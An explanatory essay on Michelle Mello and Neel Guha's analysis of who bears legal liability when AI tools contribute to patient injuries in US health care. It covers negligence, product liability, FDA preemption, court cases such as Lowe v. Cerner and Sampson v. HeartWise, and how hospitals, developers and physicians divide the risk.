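# Michelle Mello and Neel Guha on liability and oversight for AI in health care

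## Who Mello and Guha are, and how US law treats injuries from medical software

Michelle Mello and Neel Guha, legal scholars in the United States, study who pays when an AI tool contributes to a patient's injury. Hospitals use such tools to predict which patients will develop sepsis, help read scans and draft notes of clinic visits. The tools make errors, and some of these reach patients. US law has no separate rules for the resulting injuries, so judges apply tort law, the general law of compensation for injury. Tort law is mostly state law, and it developed around careless people and faulty physical goods.

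Mello is a professor of law at Stanford Law School and of health policy at Stanford's medical school. According to her faculty page, Stanford Law School's *Michelle M. Mello*, she came to Stanford from the Harvard School of Public Health in 2014 and has written more than 250 articles on subjects including medical liability, vaccines, research ethics and AI. In *Supportive Structures for Healthcare AI Innovation and Adoption*, Mello (2025) described the Stanford lab she co-directs, which examines the risks and ethical problems of AI tools proposed for Stanford Health Care, a system that treats more than one million patients a year. Her team interviews clinicians, developers and patients, then advises the committee of senior executives that decides which tools to deploy.

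Guha took a master's degree in machine learning at Carnegie Mellon, then entered Stanford's joint programme for a law degree and a computer science doctorate. He was in his fourth year there when the study with Mello appeared. According to Columbia Law School's *Neel Guha*, he joined that school's faculty as an associate professor on 1 July 2026, with first-year Torts as his initial course and his doctorate due in September.

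The *New England Journal of Medicine* published Mello and Guha's study, *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools*, online on 17 January 2024. Their policy brief, *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, followed in February. Mello testified to the Senate Finance Committee on 8 February 2024 (*Facilitating Responsible Governance of Healthcare AI Tools*) and to the health subcommittee of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce on 3 September 2025 (*Supportive Structures*).

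### The question, and the worry about fear

Mello and Guha ask who will be liable when the use of AI contributes to a patient's injury. Their advice focuses on tools with a human in the loop, meaning that a person, usually a doctor or nurse, reviews the output before it affects the patient. One example is a program that suggests a diagnosis to a doctor. Mello and Guha leave aside fully autonomous systems, such as a program that changes the rate of an infusion pump by itself, because these systems raise additional issues.

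Mello thinks a human reviewer may make a hospital legally less safe. Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024) reports a talk in which she said that tools relying on people may be more likely to bring liability to hospitals and clinicians, because a plaintiff can tie the error to how a person interacted with the computer.

Mello and Guha also worry that too much fear of lawsuits can hurt patients. Some lawyers, they write, give health care organisations "dire warnings about liability". Yet older decision-support software helped prevent errors and malpractice claims, and medicine has been slow to reduce diagnostic errors by other means. A hospital that turns down a good tool therefore leaves its patients exposed to mistakes the tool would have caught, and at some point the refusal may itself become malpractice. Uncertainty about liability also makes it more expensive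 for developers to raise money, and so affects which tools they build and what they charge.

It is less clear how much harm this fear does, and nobody in this exchange has counted the patients injured by caution. Mello told Scope, Stanford Medicine's blog, that she and Guha had found no lawyers telling clients to keep AI out of medical settings. They had found presentation materials with strong warnings, which in her opinion could lead to overly conservative decisions. In 2025, however, she told the House that fear was "currently chilling adoption", and that this helped to explain why note-taking and other administrative software was the largest area of use. That is plausible, but hospitals may also prefer note-taking software for other reasons, such as bad notes being easier to correct than bad diagnoses.

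The argument that the fear is exaggerated is somewhat stronger. Mello notes in her teaching slides, *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, that few negligent injuries become claims and that plaintiffs in AI cases face significant legal hurdles. She also lists reasons for worry, among them that AI tools undergo less testing than some other clinical innovations and that one error may be repeated across many patients.

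### What an injured patient has to prove

A hypothetical patient, Ms. Hale, arrives at a hospital with a blood clot in her lung. The hospital has licensed an AI tool that reads a patient's record and recommends a dose of a blood thinner. Ms. Hale has weak kidneys, so her body clears the drug slowly. The developer trained the tool on very few people with this condition, and the dose it recommends is too high. Her doctor accepts it, she bleeds into her brain, and she loses the use of her right arm.

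Ms. Hale can sue the doctor, the hospital, the developer or all of them. The basic claim is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care that injures someone to whom care is owed. She must show that each of four elements is more likely than not: the defendant owed her a duty of care, the defendant breached that duty by falling below the standard of care (the level of care the law expects in the circumstances), she suffered an injury, and the breach caused it. Her injury is clear enough, so the dispute will be over the other three elements, which apply differently to each defendant.

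**The doctor.** A doctor owes a duty to any patient under treatment, so the first question in dispute is whether the doctor breached it. Negligence by a health professional is medical malpractice, and courts have traditionally measured it by custom, meaning what a reasonable practitioner in the same specialty would have done in similar circumstances. Expert witnesses describe that custom to the jury. The test favours usual practice, so a doctor who gave more than the usual dose on the software's advice is more exposed to liability than a colleague who ignored the software, at least until following such advice becomes normal practice.

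Mello points out that the test is shifting. In 2024 the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of the law that the American Law Institute prepares for judges, defined the standard as the care, skill and knowledge that similar providers regard as competent. Customary care can fall short of that standard. Suppose most hospital doctors accept the tool's dose without looking at the kidney results. Their habit protects Ms. Hale's doctor under the custom test, but under the newer test, "It should be no defense that many other providers render similarly deficient care." Mello's slides call this the current standard, but a Restatement doesn't bind a state's courts until the state's judges adopt it, so the older test may still govern Ms. Hale's case.

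Under either test, she must show that accepting the recommendation was unreasonable. The law treats a person as careless only if a reasonable person in the same position would have foreseen the danger. Models often perform well on some groups of patients and badly on others, and Mello and Guha argue that this makes it hard to prove that anyone should have foreseen a particular error. If the tool had been right for the doctor's last two hundred patients, the doctor had little reason to doubt it. Ms. Hale's case is much stronger if her kidney results were on the same screen as the dose.

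**The hospital.** If the doctor is an employee, the hospital is liable for the doctor's negligence on the job, and Ms. Hale doesn't have to show that the hospital itself did anything wrong. If the doctor is an independent contractor, as many hospital doctors are, she would usually have to show that the hospital presented the doctor as its own and that she relied on this.

She can also claim that the hospital itself was negligent because it bought the tool without checking how well it worked for people with weak kidneys, failed to install an update, or didn't tell staff about the tool's weaknesses. The standard is then what a reasonable hospital would have done. Mello told the House that most health care organisations do little vetting of AI tools before using them, so a hospital that did none can argue that it acted like its peers. That argument may fail, because in ordinary negligence law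 common practice is evidence of reasonable care but not proof of it.

**The developer.** Ms. Hale has never dealt with the developer, and unlike the doctor's duty to her, the developer's is open to argument. Mello asks whether developers owe patients any duty when a human makes the final decision. If a court finds that they do, Ms. Hale must still prove carelessness, for example by showing that a reasonable developer would have tested the tool on patients like her.

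Product liability, which holds makers and sellers responsible for injuries caused by defective products, was meant to spare injured people that task. Its strict form, which spread through the states from the 1960s, makes the seller of a defective product liable even if the seller took all possible care. A product can be defective because of a manufacturing error, inadequate warnings, or an unsafe design. Ms. Hale's copy of the software is the same as every other copy, so a manufacturing defect is unlikely. A missing warning about weak kidneys is more promising, though HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* describes how hard it is to write such warnings for software whose outputs are probabilities, since a developer has to disclose known ways of failing without overstating the risk or making the tool useless.

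The natural complaint is about the software's design. In most states, the plaintiff must identify a reasonable alternative design that would have been safer and show that the injury was foreseeable. An engineer can propose a wider base for a ladder and test it. According to the *New England Journal* article, in a passage reprinted by the legal news site JD Supra, plaintiffs can suggest better training data or validation for a trained model, but the concept is difficult to apply. Ms. Hale's expert would have to show that a model trained on more kidney patients would have given her a lower dose without making the tool more dangerous for everyone else. The expert would need access to the model and the data, both of which the developer holds.

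All of this assumes that the software is a product, which courts have been reluctant to say because the traditional definition covers physical things. Judges have also tended to see a decision-support program as closer to a service, since it offers a recommendation and a doctor decides. The definition is loosening as manufacturers build software into physical goods, and Mello told Scope that there was already case law treating autonomous driving software as a product. She also said the label matters to developers who disclaim all responsibility in their terms of use, because courts have historically not enforced such disclaimers when a product's maker uses them to escape liability for personal injury.

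The remaining element, causation, may be the hardest to prove. Some patients bleed on the correct dose, so Ms. Hale has to show that the excess caused the bleeding. The defence can also argue that the tool made no difference because the doctor would have chosen an equally bad dose without it. Mello raises this problem for areas of medicine in which doctors do better with AI than alone. Against the developer, Ms. Hale must also show that the wrong number came from a defect, which is difficult when nobody can trace how the model arrived at it. In the talk that Stanford HAI reported, Mello concluded from this difficulty that a poor model nobody can explain may be less likely to produce a lawsuit than a better one that is easy to understand.

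### When federal law blocks the claim

A claim against a developer can also fail, whatever its merits, because federal law blocks some injury claims under state law. This rule is called preemption, and for medical devices it depends on how the device reached the market. Full premarket approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) blocks such claims, but clearance through the agency's lighter review, known as 510(k), generally does not. In the policy brief, Mello and Guha write more loosely that preemption prevents personal injury claims in state courts over certain devices that the FDA has already "cleared". Preemption applies in federal courts as well, because it displaces the state rule behind the claim.

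The rule comes from the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, which bar states from imposing requirements related to a device's safety or effectiveness that are "different from, or in addition to" a federal requirement for that device. Two Supreme Court cases define when the rule applies. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court allowed a patient to sue over a failed pacemaker. The FDA had cleared the pacemaker through 510(k), a process that checks whether a new device is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on the market. The Court held that this review concerns equivalence and sets no safety requirement for the particular device, so state law had no federal requirement to conflict with.

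*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) had the opposite result. In 1996, a balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's coronary artery after his doctor used it in a type of artery that the label ruled out and inflated it beyond its rated pressure. Riegel and his wife sued the maker in federal court under New York law. The catheter had premarket approval, and in the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, Justice Scalia reasoned that such approval imposes federal requirements on a specific device. The FDA spends an average of 1,200 hours on each application, approves a device only with reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective, and forbids later changes that affect either without its permission. Scalia counted state duties of care as "requirements" too, because a jury that awards damages is in effect telling the maker to build the device differently. Federal law therefore overrode the state claims.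 The vote was 8 to 1. The Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* explains that the ruling bars claims of strict liability, breach of implied warranty, and negligence in design, testing, manufacturing and labelling, so far as these add to or differ from the federal requirements.

Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, found it hard to believe that Congress would silently take away every judicial remedy from people injured by approved devices. Scalia answered that a preemption clause does exactly this by its terms. He also argued that a jury sees the patient a design has hurt but not the patients it has helped, who are not in court. State claims can still go ahead if they merely "parallel" the federal requirements and add nothing to them, such as a claim that the maker departed from the approved specifications. The Court declined to decide whether the Riegels had made such a claim.

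In practice, preemption protects few AI developers. In 2005, according to FindLaw's text of the opinion, the FDA authorised 3,148 devices through 510(k) and gave premarket approval to 32. Nearly all AI devices have come through 510(k). A smaller number have used De Novo, a route for new devices of low or moderate risk with no earlier equivalent, and the Supreme Court has not ruled on whether that route preempts state claims. If Ms. Hale's dosing tool had 510(k) clearance, she could sue its developer. If it had premarket approval, most of her claims against the developer would be preempted, but she could still sue the doctor and the hospital for their own carelessness.

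The tool may not be a regulated device. Federal law excludes much administrative software, as well as some programs that advise clinicians, if the clinician can independently review the basis for the advice. A dosing tool that showed its reasons might qualify, but an opaque one probably would not. Mello told the House that the FDA has not cleared most health care AI tools, including many that matter for patient safety, and cannot do so under its present authority.

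Device preemption does not apply to these tools, which helps Ms. Hale. But she also lacks an official statement of what the tool is for. Mello asks what counts as a misuse the developer could not have foreseen when there are no FDA-approved uses and no established pattern of use. A developer could argue that nobody should have relied on its software for a patient with weak kidneys, and the court would have no approved label to check that argument against.

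## What the court decisions show about who can be held liable

To see how judges had handled such claims, Mello and Guha reviewed 803 court cases and analysed 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI or other software, in health care and elsewhere. They included ordinary software because AI had seldom come up in legal decisions. Even so, they call the signals from case law "somewhat faint" in their abstract. The medical cases concern software that manages care or a hospital's resources, software that clinicians consult before making a decision, and software inside devices.

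### Software that manages care or resources

The most detailed decision about a developer is *Ruby Lowe v. Cerner Corporation* (2022), from the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia. Michael Taylor, aged 25, had his gall bladder removed at a Virginia hospital in April 2016. He had sleep apnea, so his surgeon wanted a monitor to measure the oxygen in his blood continuously and sound an alarm if it fell. At 4:34 p.m. she entered the order in Cerner's software, choosing "daily" and "once" from two menus. Choosing "once" set the start time to 10 a.m. the next day, a default the hospital had picked to suit its pharmacy, but the screen still displayed 4:34 p.m.

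The later time did appear on a list of 30 orders awaiting her signature. But the oxygen order came last, she had to scroll to see its details, and the software let her approve the whole list at once. Taylor spent the night without the monitor. The surgeon found him unresponsive at about 10:30 a.m., and he now has brain damage and cannot walk or bathe on his own.

Taylor's grandmother, Ruby Lowe, settled with the hospital and the surgeon's employer. She also sued Cerner for $50 million. The trial judge gave Cerner summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when no reasonable jury could find for the other side. The judge did so partly because Lowe's experts had not ruled out the surgeon and the nurses as causes.

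Two of the three appeal judges disagreed. In Virginia an injury can have several legal causes, and Cerner had to prove that someone else's carelessness was the only cause. Lowe's experts had also identified two design defects, the misleading start time and the bulk approval, and linked them to usability standards for electronic health records. A physician at another hospital had complained to Cerner in 2009 that its software had delayed a patient's medication until the next day, so a jury could find that Cerner knew of the danger and failed to warn about it.

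Judge Wilkinson, dissenting, thought Cerner was in the case only because it had "a deep pocket". Hospital staff had used the software for six years without mishap, and in Taylor's case they had missed a check of his vital signs and his anaesthesiologist's separate order for the same monitor.

Mello and Guha describe *Lowe* loosely. They write in their policy brief that the court "upheld" a claim about drug-management software that misled doctors into thinking they had scheduled a medication. The surgeon had in fact ordered monitoring, and the judges sent the case back for trial without finding Cerner at fault. Their opinion is unpublished and does not bind later courts in the circuit.

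In *Henley J. Ambrose v. Saint Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta, Inc* (2014), the Georgia Court of Appeals reinstated a patient's suit against a hospital. Ambrose said that a surgical microscope had burned his back during spinal surgery in 2010, and he alleged that the hospital had failed to update the software that controlled the microscope's lamps. The trial judge had dismissed the suit because Ambrose did not file an expert's affidavit with his complaint, as Georgia requires for malpractice claims. The appeal judges disagreed because supplying unsafe equipment can be ordinary negligence, which needs no affidavit. They did not decide whether the hospital had skipped an update or whether an update would have prevented the burns.

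Mello and Guha explain this result by saying the software managed administrative functions, but that is an odd description of a program that controls surgical lamps. The judges distinguished professional decisions from routine acts. By that reasoning, a hospital that neglects to update a diagnostic tool could also face an ordinary negligence claim.

### Software that clinicians consult: *Sampson v. HeartWise*

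Joshua Sampson was 29 when he visited a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, in August 2015. His father had died at 56 of a congenital heart defect, and the family wanted to know whether they had inherited it. The Alabama Supreme Court described what followed in its May 2023 decision, *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, which later summaries often simplify.

Two family doctors owned the clinic and licensed a screening program from HeartWise, a Texas company. Clinic staff ran up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose employees entered them into its software. The software compared each result with protocols from a cardiac screening centre at the University of Minnesota and generated a report marking it "normal" or "abnormal". No independent doctor reviewed the data before the report went back to the clinic.

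Sampson's report gave advice about his weight, diet, smoking, sleep and anxiety. It listed his heart ultrasound and his electrocardiogram (EKG, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity) as normal. One of the clinic's doctors had read the EKG himself, so the software was relaying a physician's opinion of it. The same doctor testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound film before Sampson died and that, as far as he knew, HeartWise received only the measurements. Sampson's mother recalled a nurse practitioner telling him in September, in substance, that he was healthy. He collapsed and died on 5 October. The autopsy found an arrhythmia caused by hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a congenital heart condition.

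His widow, Alicia Sampson, sued for wrongful death. She alleged that the doctors had misread the EKG and the ultrasound, missed the disease and failed to refer him to a cardiologist. She accused HeartWise of the same negligence. She also accused HeartWise and the clinic of fraud, because the advertising had presented the program as able to detect heart disease. In 2022 the trial judge granted summary judgment to every defendant.

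The Alabama Supreme Court revived the negligence claims against the doctors and the clinic for a procedural reason. These defendants had asked for summary judgment only on fraud, so the trial judge should not have ruled on negligence. Two of the nine justices dissented on this point because the widow had not first raised the error with the trial judge. None of the justices considered whether a careful doctor would have questioned the report.

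Mello and Guha read more into the ruling. They write that the software "wrongly classified" Sampson as normal, and that the case could go to trial on the allegation that the doctors should have scrutinised its output. The widow may well argue this at trial, but the justices did not endorse the argument, and they found no evidence that the software had made a mistake with the data it received.

The negligence claim against HeartWise failed partly because the licence agreement left the clinic with "final decision-making authority with respect to patient care". Interpreting scans, diagnosing disease and referring patients were therefore the doctors' tasks. HeartWise had to enter the data correctly and supply accurate protocols, and the widow had not alleged that it did either badly. Her lawyers argued on appeal that HeartWise had chosen inadequate tests, but the complaint did not include that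 claim and her experts had not supported it. One of them, a cardiologist, testified that he was not criticising HeartWise. The justices added that the alleged errors were errors of medical care, which fall under Alabama's malpractice statute, and both sides agreed that the statute did not cover HeartWise.

The licence determined which mistakes HeartWise could be held liable for, but it did not excuse the company from all of them. The justices accepted that a material mistake in a report could foreseeably injure a patient. A plaintiff with evidence of faulty protocols would have a much better case.

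The fraud claim against HeartWise survived. It concerned the company's advertising, so the licence did not affect it. Sampson's mother testified that the family had probably looked at HeartWise's website together before booking, and eight justices thought this was enough for a jury to find that he had relied on the advertising. The ninth pointed to the clinic's intake form, on which Sampson had said he heard of the clinic through his sister. The fraud claim against the clinic failed because he had already made his appointment when he saw the sign and brochure in its waiting room. The court did not decide whether the advertising was false or had caused his death, because the defendants had not raised those points with the trial judge.

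Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, summarises this as a developer escaping liability because its licence left final decisions to doctors. That describes the negligence claim but omits the fraud claim, which could still have made HeartWise liable.

### An algorithm outside medicine, and software inside devices

According to Mello and Guha, some courts have allowed negligence claims against developers of advisory software, but in one non-medical case judges dismissed design defect claims on the grounds that algorithms are not products. The policy brief does not name that case, but the description fits the Third Circuit's *June Rodgers v. Christopher Christie* (2020).

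June Rodgers's son was murdered, allegedly by a man a New Jersey court had released before trial a few days earlier. The state's pretrial system used a formula that estimates whether a defendant will flee or endanger the community. Rodgers sued the foundation responsible for the formula under New Jersey's product liability statute. The judges held that the formula was not a product because the foundation did not distribute it commercially, which Rodgers did not dispute on appeal, and because it was neither a physical thing nor comparable to one. They added that strict liability for distributing ideas would raise serious free speech concerns under the First Amendment.

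This opinion protects medical developers less than it may seem to. A company that sells software to hospitals distributes it commercially, so the first reason would not apply. The opinion is also not binding precedent. In *Lowe*, the Fourth Circuit applied Virginia's product liability rules to Cerner's software without any dispute over whether it was a product.

When a device such as an implant, surgical robot or monitor contains software, patients may sue the people who use and maintain the device or the company that made it. Mello and Guha's example is *Seargeant v. Orthopedic Associates Medical Clinic*, in which physicians, a technician and a clinic faced a suit after an error in reprogramming an infusion pump gave a patient a lethal dose of morphine. They cite the case to show whom patients sue and do not give its outcome. They report that claims against device makers often fail because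 plaintiffs treat the malfunction itself as the defect, while courts require them to identify a specific design flaw.

### How well the three trends hold up

Mello and Guha identify three trends in the decisions. Plaintiffs struggle when they cannot identify a specific design defect. Uneven performance across patient groups makes errors hard to foresee. Courts do not appear to distinguish AI from traditional software, so a ruling about one may affect the other.

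*Lowe* and *Sampson* both fit the point about specific defects. Lowe's experts could describe exactly what was wrong with two screens, while Sampson's experts found no fault with the design of HeartWise's program. But neither plaintiff faced an opaque model. Anyone can look at an order screen, and the claim against HeartWise failed because of what the widow's lawyers alleged and what her experts said. Mello and Guha also claim that AI makes it harder to show a specific defect. That claim rests on how the technology works, and it is probably right. Even though the defects in *Lowe* were visible, the parties produced some 32,000 pages of documents and testimony, and the case involved seven experts.

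The argument about patient groups has less support. None of the four opinions described here was decided on it, and the evidence in *Sampson* weighs against it. The widow's cardiologist testified that the program suited people in their fifties and that the clinic should never have put a 29-year-old through it. On that view, a known difference between groups makes a mistake easier to foresee. Physicians can plausibly say that an error surprised them if they don't know which patients the tool works for, but not if their hospital has circulated the tool's results by age.

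Courts may have treated AI like older software because they have had little occasion to do otherwise. Cerner's product was an ordering system, HeartWise's compared measurements with protocols, and New Jersey's formula combined various factors into a score. No party in these cases needed a judge to say how a model that learns from data differs from a program whose rules people wrote. The worry about spillover is still reasonable, because a developer of a trained model can cite *Rodgers* as persuasive authority even though the judges in that case considered a much simpler tool.

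Few of the 51 decisions concern modern AI, and they are not a count of injuries caused by AI. They also don't give a success rate, because most settled claims never produce a published decision. In *Lowe*, for example, the hospital and the surgeon's employer settled, so the opinion is about the developer, the one defendant that had not. Counting opinions would suggest that the developer bore the risk, even though the health care defendants had already agreed to settle. Mello says in her teaching slides that there is "scant evidence" of software-related claims to date, which may mean that there are few injuries or that few patients learn that software played a part.

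In *Lowe*, *Ambrose*, *Sampson* and *Rodgers*, the judges were deciding before any trial whether a claim could go forward. Their decisions show whom a patient can sue and what the patient must allege, but none of the judges found that a doctor, a hospital or a developer had been careless.

### Will the courts cope?

Mello co-authored *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow*, a report from a summit held by the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA), which published it on 13 October 2025 (Stanford Law School, *JAMA Report Co-Authored by Stanford Professor Michelle Mello Calls for Stronger Oversight*, 2025). In The Guardian's *AI could make it harder to establish blame for medical failings* (2025), she said that courts were well equipped to resolve the legal issues, but she was concerned that this takes time and will bring inconsistent rulings at first.

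Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor and another co-author, stressed the familiar difficulties patients face in learning how a system works, identifying alternative designs and proving causation, according to Health Tech World's *AI could bring healthcare liability challenges, experts warn* (2025). He added that the defendants may blame one another and that their contracts may already have shifted liability between them.

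These views are compatible, since a court can apply the law competently even when a patient cannot get the evidence. The cases support parts of both. Taylor was injured in 2016, and the appeal judges did not send his case to trial until late 2022. Sampson died in 2015, and his widow's claims went back to the trial court in 2023. Cerner blamed the surgeon, the nurses and the hospital, as Cohen would expect, and the trial judge accepted the argument. The appeal judges corrected him, which gives some support to Mello's confidence, but the plaintiff had to be able to pay for experts and an appeal. A patient with a smaller injury might never find a lawyer willing to take the case.

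### Rulings since 2024

The clearest change has come from a case outside medicine. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the company behind the Character.AI chatbot after her teenage son's suicide, and a federal trial judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims. The judge treated the app as a product for claims based on defects in the app, but not for claims based on the ideas or expressions in it. Other courts need not follow this early trial court ruling, but it gives plaintiffs a way around the reasoning in *Rodgers* by letting them challenge how the software works rather than what it tells people.

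That distinction would be awkward to apply in a hospital. A misleading order screen like Cerner's is plainly a matter of design. The excessive dose recommended to the hypothetical Ms. Hale is harder to classify. Her complaint is about the advice itself, but she could argue that the advice was wrong because of how the developer trained the model.

Observers disagree about where the courts are heading. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, who studies the role of algorithms in society, told Bettelheim in November 2026 that courts around the country are concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does. The article cites no rulings to support this. HLC's 2026 overview finds that courts are still reluctant to call standalone software a product, though plaintiffs increasingly argue that they should. HLC's account fits the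 medical decisions better, but *Garcia* suggests that courts are becoming less reluctant when the software is for consumers.

The 2024 reading largely stands for clinical AI. HLC reports little case law on duty, causation or the division of blame when patients claim that an AI tool injured them, and no clear framework for claims against developers. It illustrates a developer's defence with *Sampson*, which Bettelheim also relies on, so the leading example in late 2026 was still a case about a screening program that a small clinic had used in 2015.

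## Who should bear the risk: physicians, hospitals or developers

Mello and Guha do not pick one party to pay for every AI injury. They advise hospitals to assess the risks of each tool separately when deciding whether to adopt it and how closely to monitor it. They estimate those risks from four factors: how likely the tool is to make errors and what kind, how likely a person or another system is to catch them in time, how much harm an uncaught error could do, and how likely an injured patient is to win compensation.

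### The four factors applied to a sepsis alert

Mello teaches with a fictional tool called VitalSign, which looks for early signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It scans 60 factors in each patient's electronic record every 15 minutes and alerts the nurse when it predicts a risk of 25% or higher. Before the hospital had VitalSign, nurses screened patients at the start of each shift, by observation and with a simpler, less accurate calculator.

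Mr. Park has just had surgery, and several of his vital signs have unusual baseline values. He develops sepsis, but VitalSign sends no alert. By the time his nurse, Ms. Dee, notices that he is getting worse and calls a physician, he is severely ill, and he dies despite proper treatment. Mello asks who, if anyone, is responsible. Her slides don't include an answer, though the four factors help identify where the danger lies.

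VitalSign checks a patient 48 times in a twelve-hour shift, whereas nurses used to check once, so it probably misses fewer patients overall. Its misses may be concentrated among people like Mr. Park, whose readings are abnormal for other reasons. A patient with a predicted risk of 24% gets no alert, so the absence of an alert does not mean that the patient is safe. A lower threshold would catch more cases but produce more false alarms, which nurses may learn to ignore. Mello counts it as an error when a clinician disregards a correct output or when the tool fits badly into the ward's routine.

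False alarms are easier to catch than missed cases. A false alarm brings a nurse to the bedside, where she can see that the patient is well. When VitalSign misses a case, no alert sends a nurse to check, and sepsis leaves little time for someone to notice by chance. If the hospital let nurses drop their old screening when it adopted VitalSign, it removed the check most likely to have caught the mistake.

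*Harm.* The third factor needs little discussion, since untreated sepsis kills.

A death can justify the cost of a lawsuit, but to win compensation Mr. Park's family would have to prove that somebody was careless and that the carelessness caused his death. If VitalSign outperforms the old screening, the developer can argue that Mr. Park would have died under the old screening too. The family's best claim may be against the hospital, particularly if it knew that the tool performed poorly on surgical patients and did not tell the nurses.

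VitalSign therefore needs close monitoring even if it is better than what it replaced. Because its dangerous errors produce no alert, the hospital would have to look for patients who developed sepsis without one, and examine surgical patients separately. *Clinical Domain*, a chapter for leaders of academic medical centres, describes a real sepsis platform at the Cleveland Clinic that identified 46% more cases than older tools across more than 760,000 patient encounters and reduced false alerts tenfold. The clinic validated the platform on its own patients first and kept monitoring it. More often, according to the chapter, hospitals rely on a vendor's accuracy figures, and the tool then performs worse on their own patients.

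The fourth factor is an odd basis for deciding how closely to monitor a tool. It measures the hospital's exposure to lawsuits, and Mello's list includes patient characteristics that make a case attractive to plaintiffs' lawyers. Damages for lost earnings are smaller when the patient is retired or poor, so a hospital that followed all four factors could watch a tool less closely because the patients the tool harms are unlikely to sue. A hospital would do better to set monitoring by the first three factors and use the fourth for decisions about insurance and contracts.

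### What a contract can do

Mello and Guha recommend that hospitals include an indemnification clause in the licence, setting out which party pays if a patient wins damages. The developer would pay for errors in the model's output, and the hospital for poor deployment or misuse. The contract could also require the developer to carry a minimum amount of insurance, because a small company could pay little if it went bankrupt. It would also set out the hospital's monitoring duties and require the developer to disclose the model's assumptions about incoming data, how it validated the model and how to audit it.

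In her slides, Mello adds that hospitals should negotiate to make the disclaimers in a developer's terms of use inapplicable. She also suggests asking at the sales meeting how similar the patients in the training data were to the hospital's own, whether the subgroups were large enough for the results to be meaningful, and what problems the developer would train users to look out for. If VitalSign's buyer had asked the last question, Ms. Dee might have known to watch Mr. Park more closely.

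The family can sue the hospital even if the contract has an indemnification clause. The clause only determines whether the hospital can recover the money afterwards, and that could be disputed here because the loss has two causes, an error in output (the missing alert) and poor deployment (abandoning the nurses' screening). The contract would need a rule for such losses, as some contracts do. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care* describes hybrid clauses that divide the risk by the source of the error. It also describes negotiated caps on liability, sometimes with a higher "supercap" for high-risk uses. A cap can leave the hospital paying most of a large award even when the developer has accepted blame.

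All this advice works only if hospitals have the power to get such terms. In 2024 Mello and Guha described a "buyer's market", with many developers competing for contracts and access to patient data. Yet Mello told the House in 2025 that developers may disclaim liability and warranties when they license their products, and so "face little consequence when things go wrong".

Both statements can be true, because the law may permit a disclaimer that a strong buyer can refuse. A large academic system with its own data scientists and lawyers is a strong buyer. A rural hospital may have neither, and any hospital will find it hard to shop around when the AI tool comes from the company that already runs its patient records. But if most hospitals had used their bargaining power well, developers would be facing consequences, so the 2025 testimony suggests the earlier brief was too optimistic about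 the typical buyer.

Newer evidence supports the same conclusion, at least for the most advanced systems. In *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner 2026), Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, describes a "standoff" between health systems and leading AI laboratories over who will control AI agents and answer for them. Agents are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Hospitals in a true buyer's market would not be stuck in a standoff, though they have not given in either. Anderson says that for now the health system is the responsible party.

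### The case for each side

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, thinks the present arrangement puts too much responsibility on doctors. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reported in October that the group's framework divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems and criticizes vendors' indemnification clauses, which can shift liability onto the buyer as well as away from it. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the group objects to treating doctors as the last safeguard against patient harm, because they have little say in how companies build these tools or how hospitals deploy them.

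In November the AMA went further, Bettelheim reports, and called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. If an organisation requires doctors to use a particular product, the AMA wants that organisation or the vendor to be responsible for harmful errors.

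The AMA's best argument concerns mistakes that a doctor cannot see. An AI system may recommend a plausible treatment based on incomplete lab results or an outdated diagnosis, and the doctor may have no way to check the inputs. A triage program may misjudge how ill a patient is before the doctor knows about the case. Suing the doctor in these situations doesn't improve the software, and if the hospital requires the tool, the doctor can't avoid the risk by declining to use it.

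The phrase "as intended" is much less clear. Most of these tools are intended for use by a doctor who checks the output. If the protection requires a real check, it may add little to existing malpractice law, which already requires doctors to act reasonably. If it does not, it would cover the doctor who accepted an excessive dose of blood thinner for the hypothetical Ms. Hale, even if her poor kidney results were on the same screen. Claims against developers are hard to prove, so a law that protected doctors without making those claims easier would leave some injured patients with nobody they could successfully sue. Compulsory insurance ensures that a developer can pay damages, but it does not make the claim easier to prove.

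The Federation of State Medical Boards takes nearly the opposite view. Healthcare Brew (2025) reports that in April 2024 the federation suggested its member boards hold clinicians, not AI makers, liable for the technology's medical errors, as with any other diagnostic tool. This position has some force because the clinician knows the patient and can refuse the advice. But the boards license and discipline doctors and do not award damages, so a rule about professional discipline need not determine who compensates the patient. In Law360, Jesse Ehrenfeld of the AMA objected that the federation's principles would create a new duty for physicians, and argued for shared liability based on who is best placed to reduce the harm. Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen was surprised by the emphasis on physicians and thought hospitals that buy or implement AI poorly should bear some liability.

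Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring performance, Bettelheim reports, because flaws in a "black box" are hard to identify from outside. A developer can examine the model and compare results from many hospitals, and may spot a pattern that no single customer could. But only the hospital knows whether its nurses have stopped screening or its doctors are clicking through warnings. The hospitals' argument is therefore strong for faults in the model but weak for faults in how a hospital uses it. Mello and Guha make roughly the same distinction in their indemnification clause.

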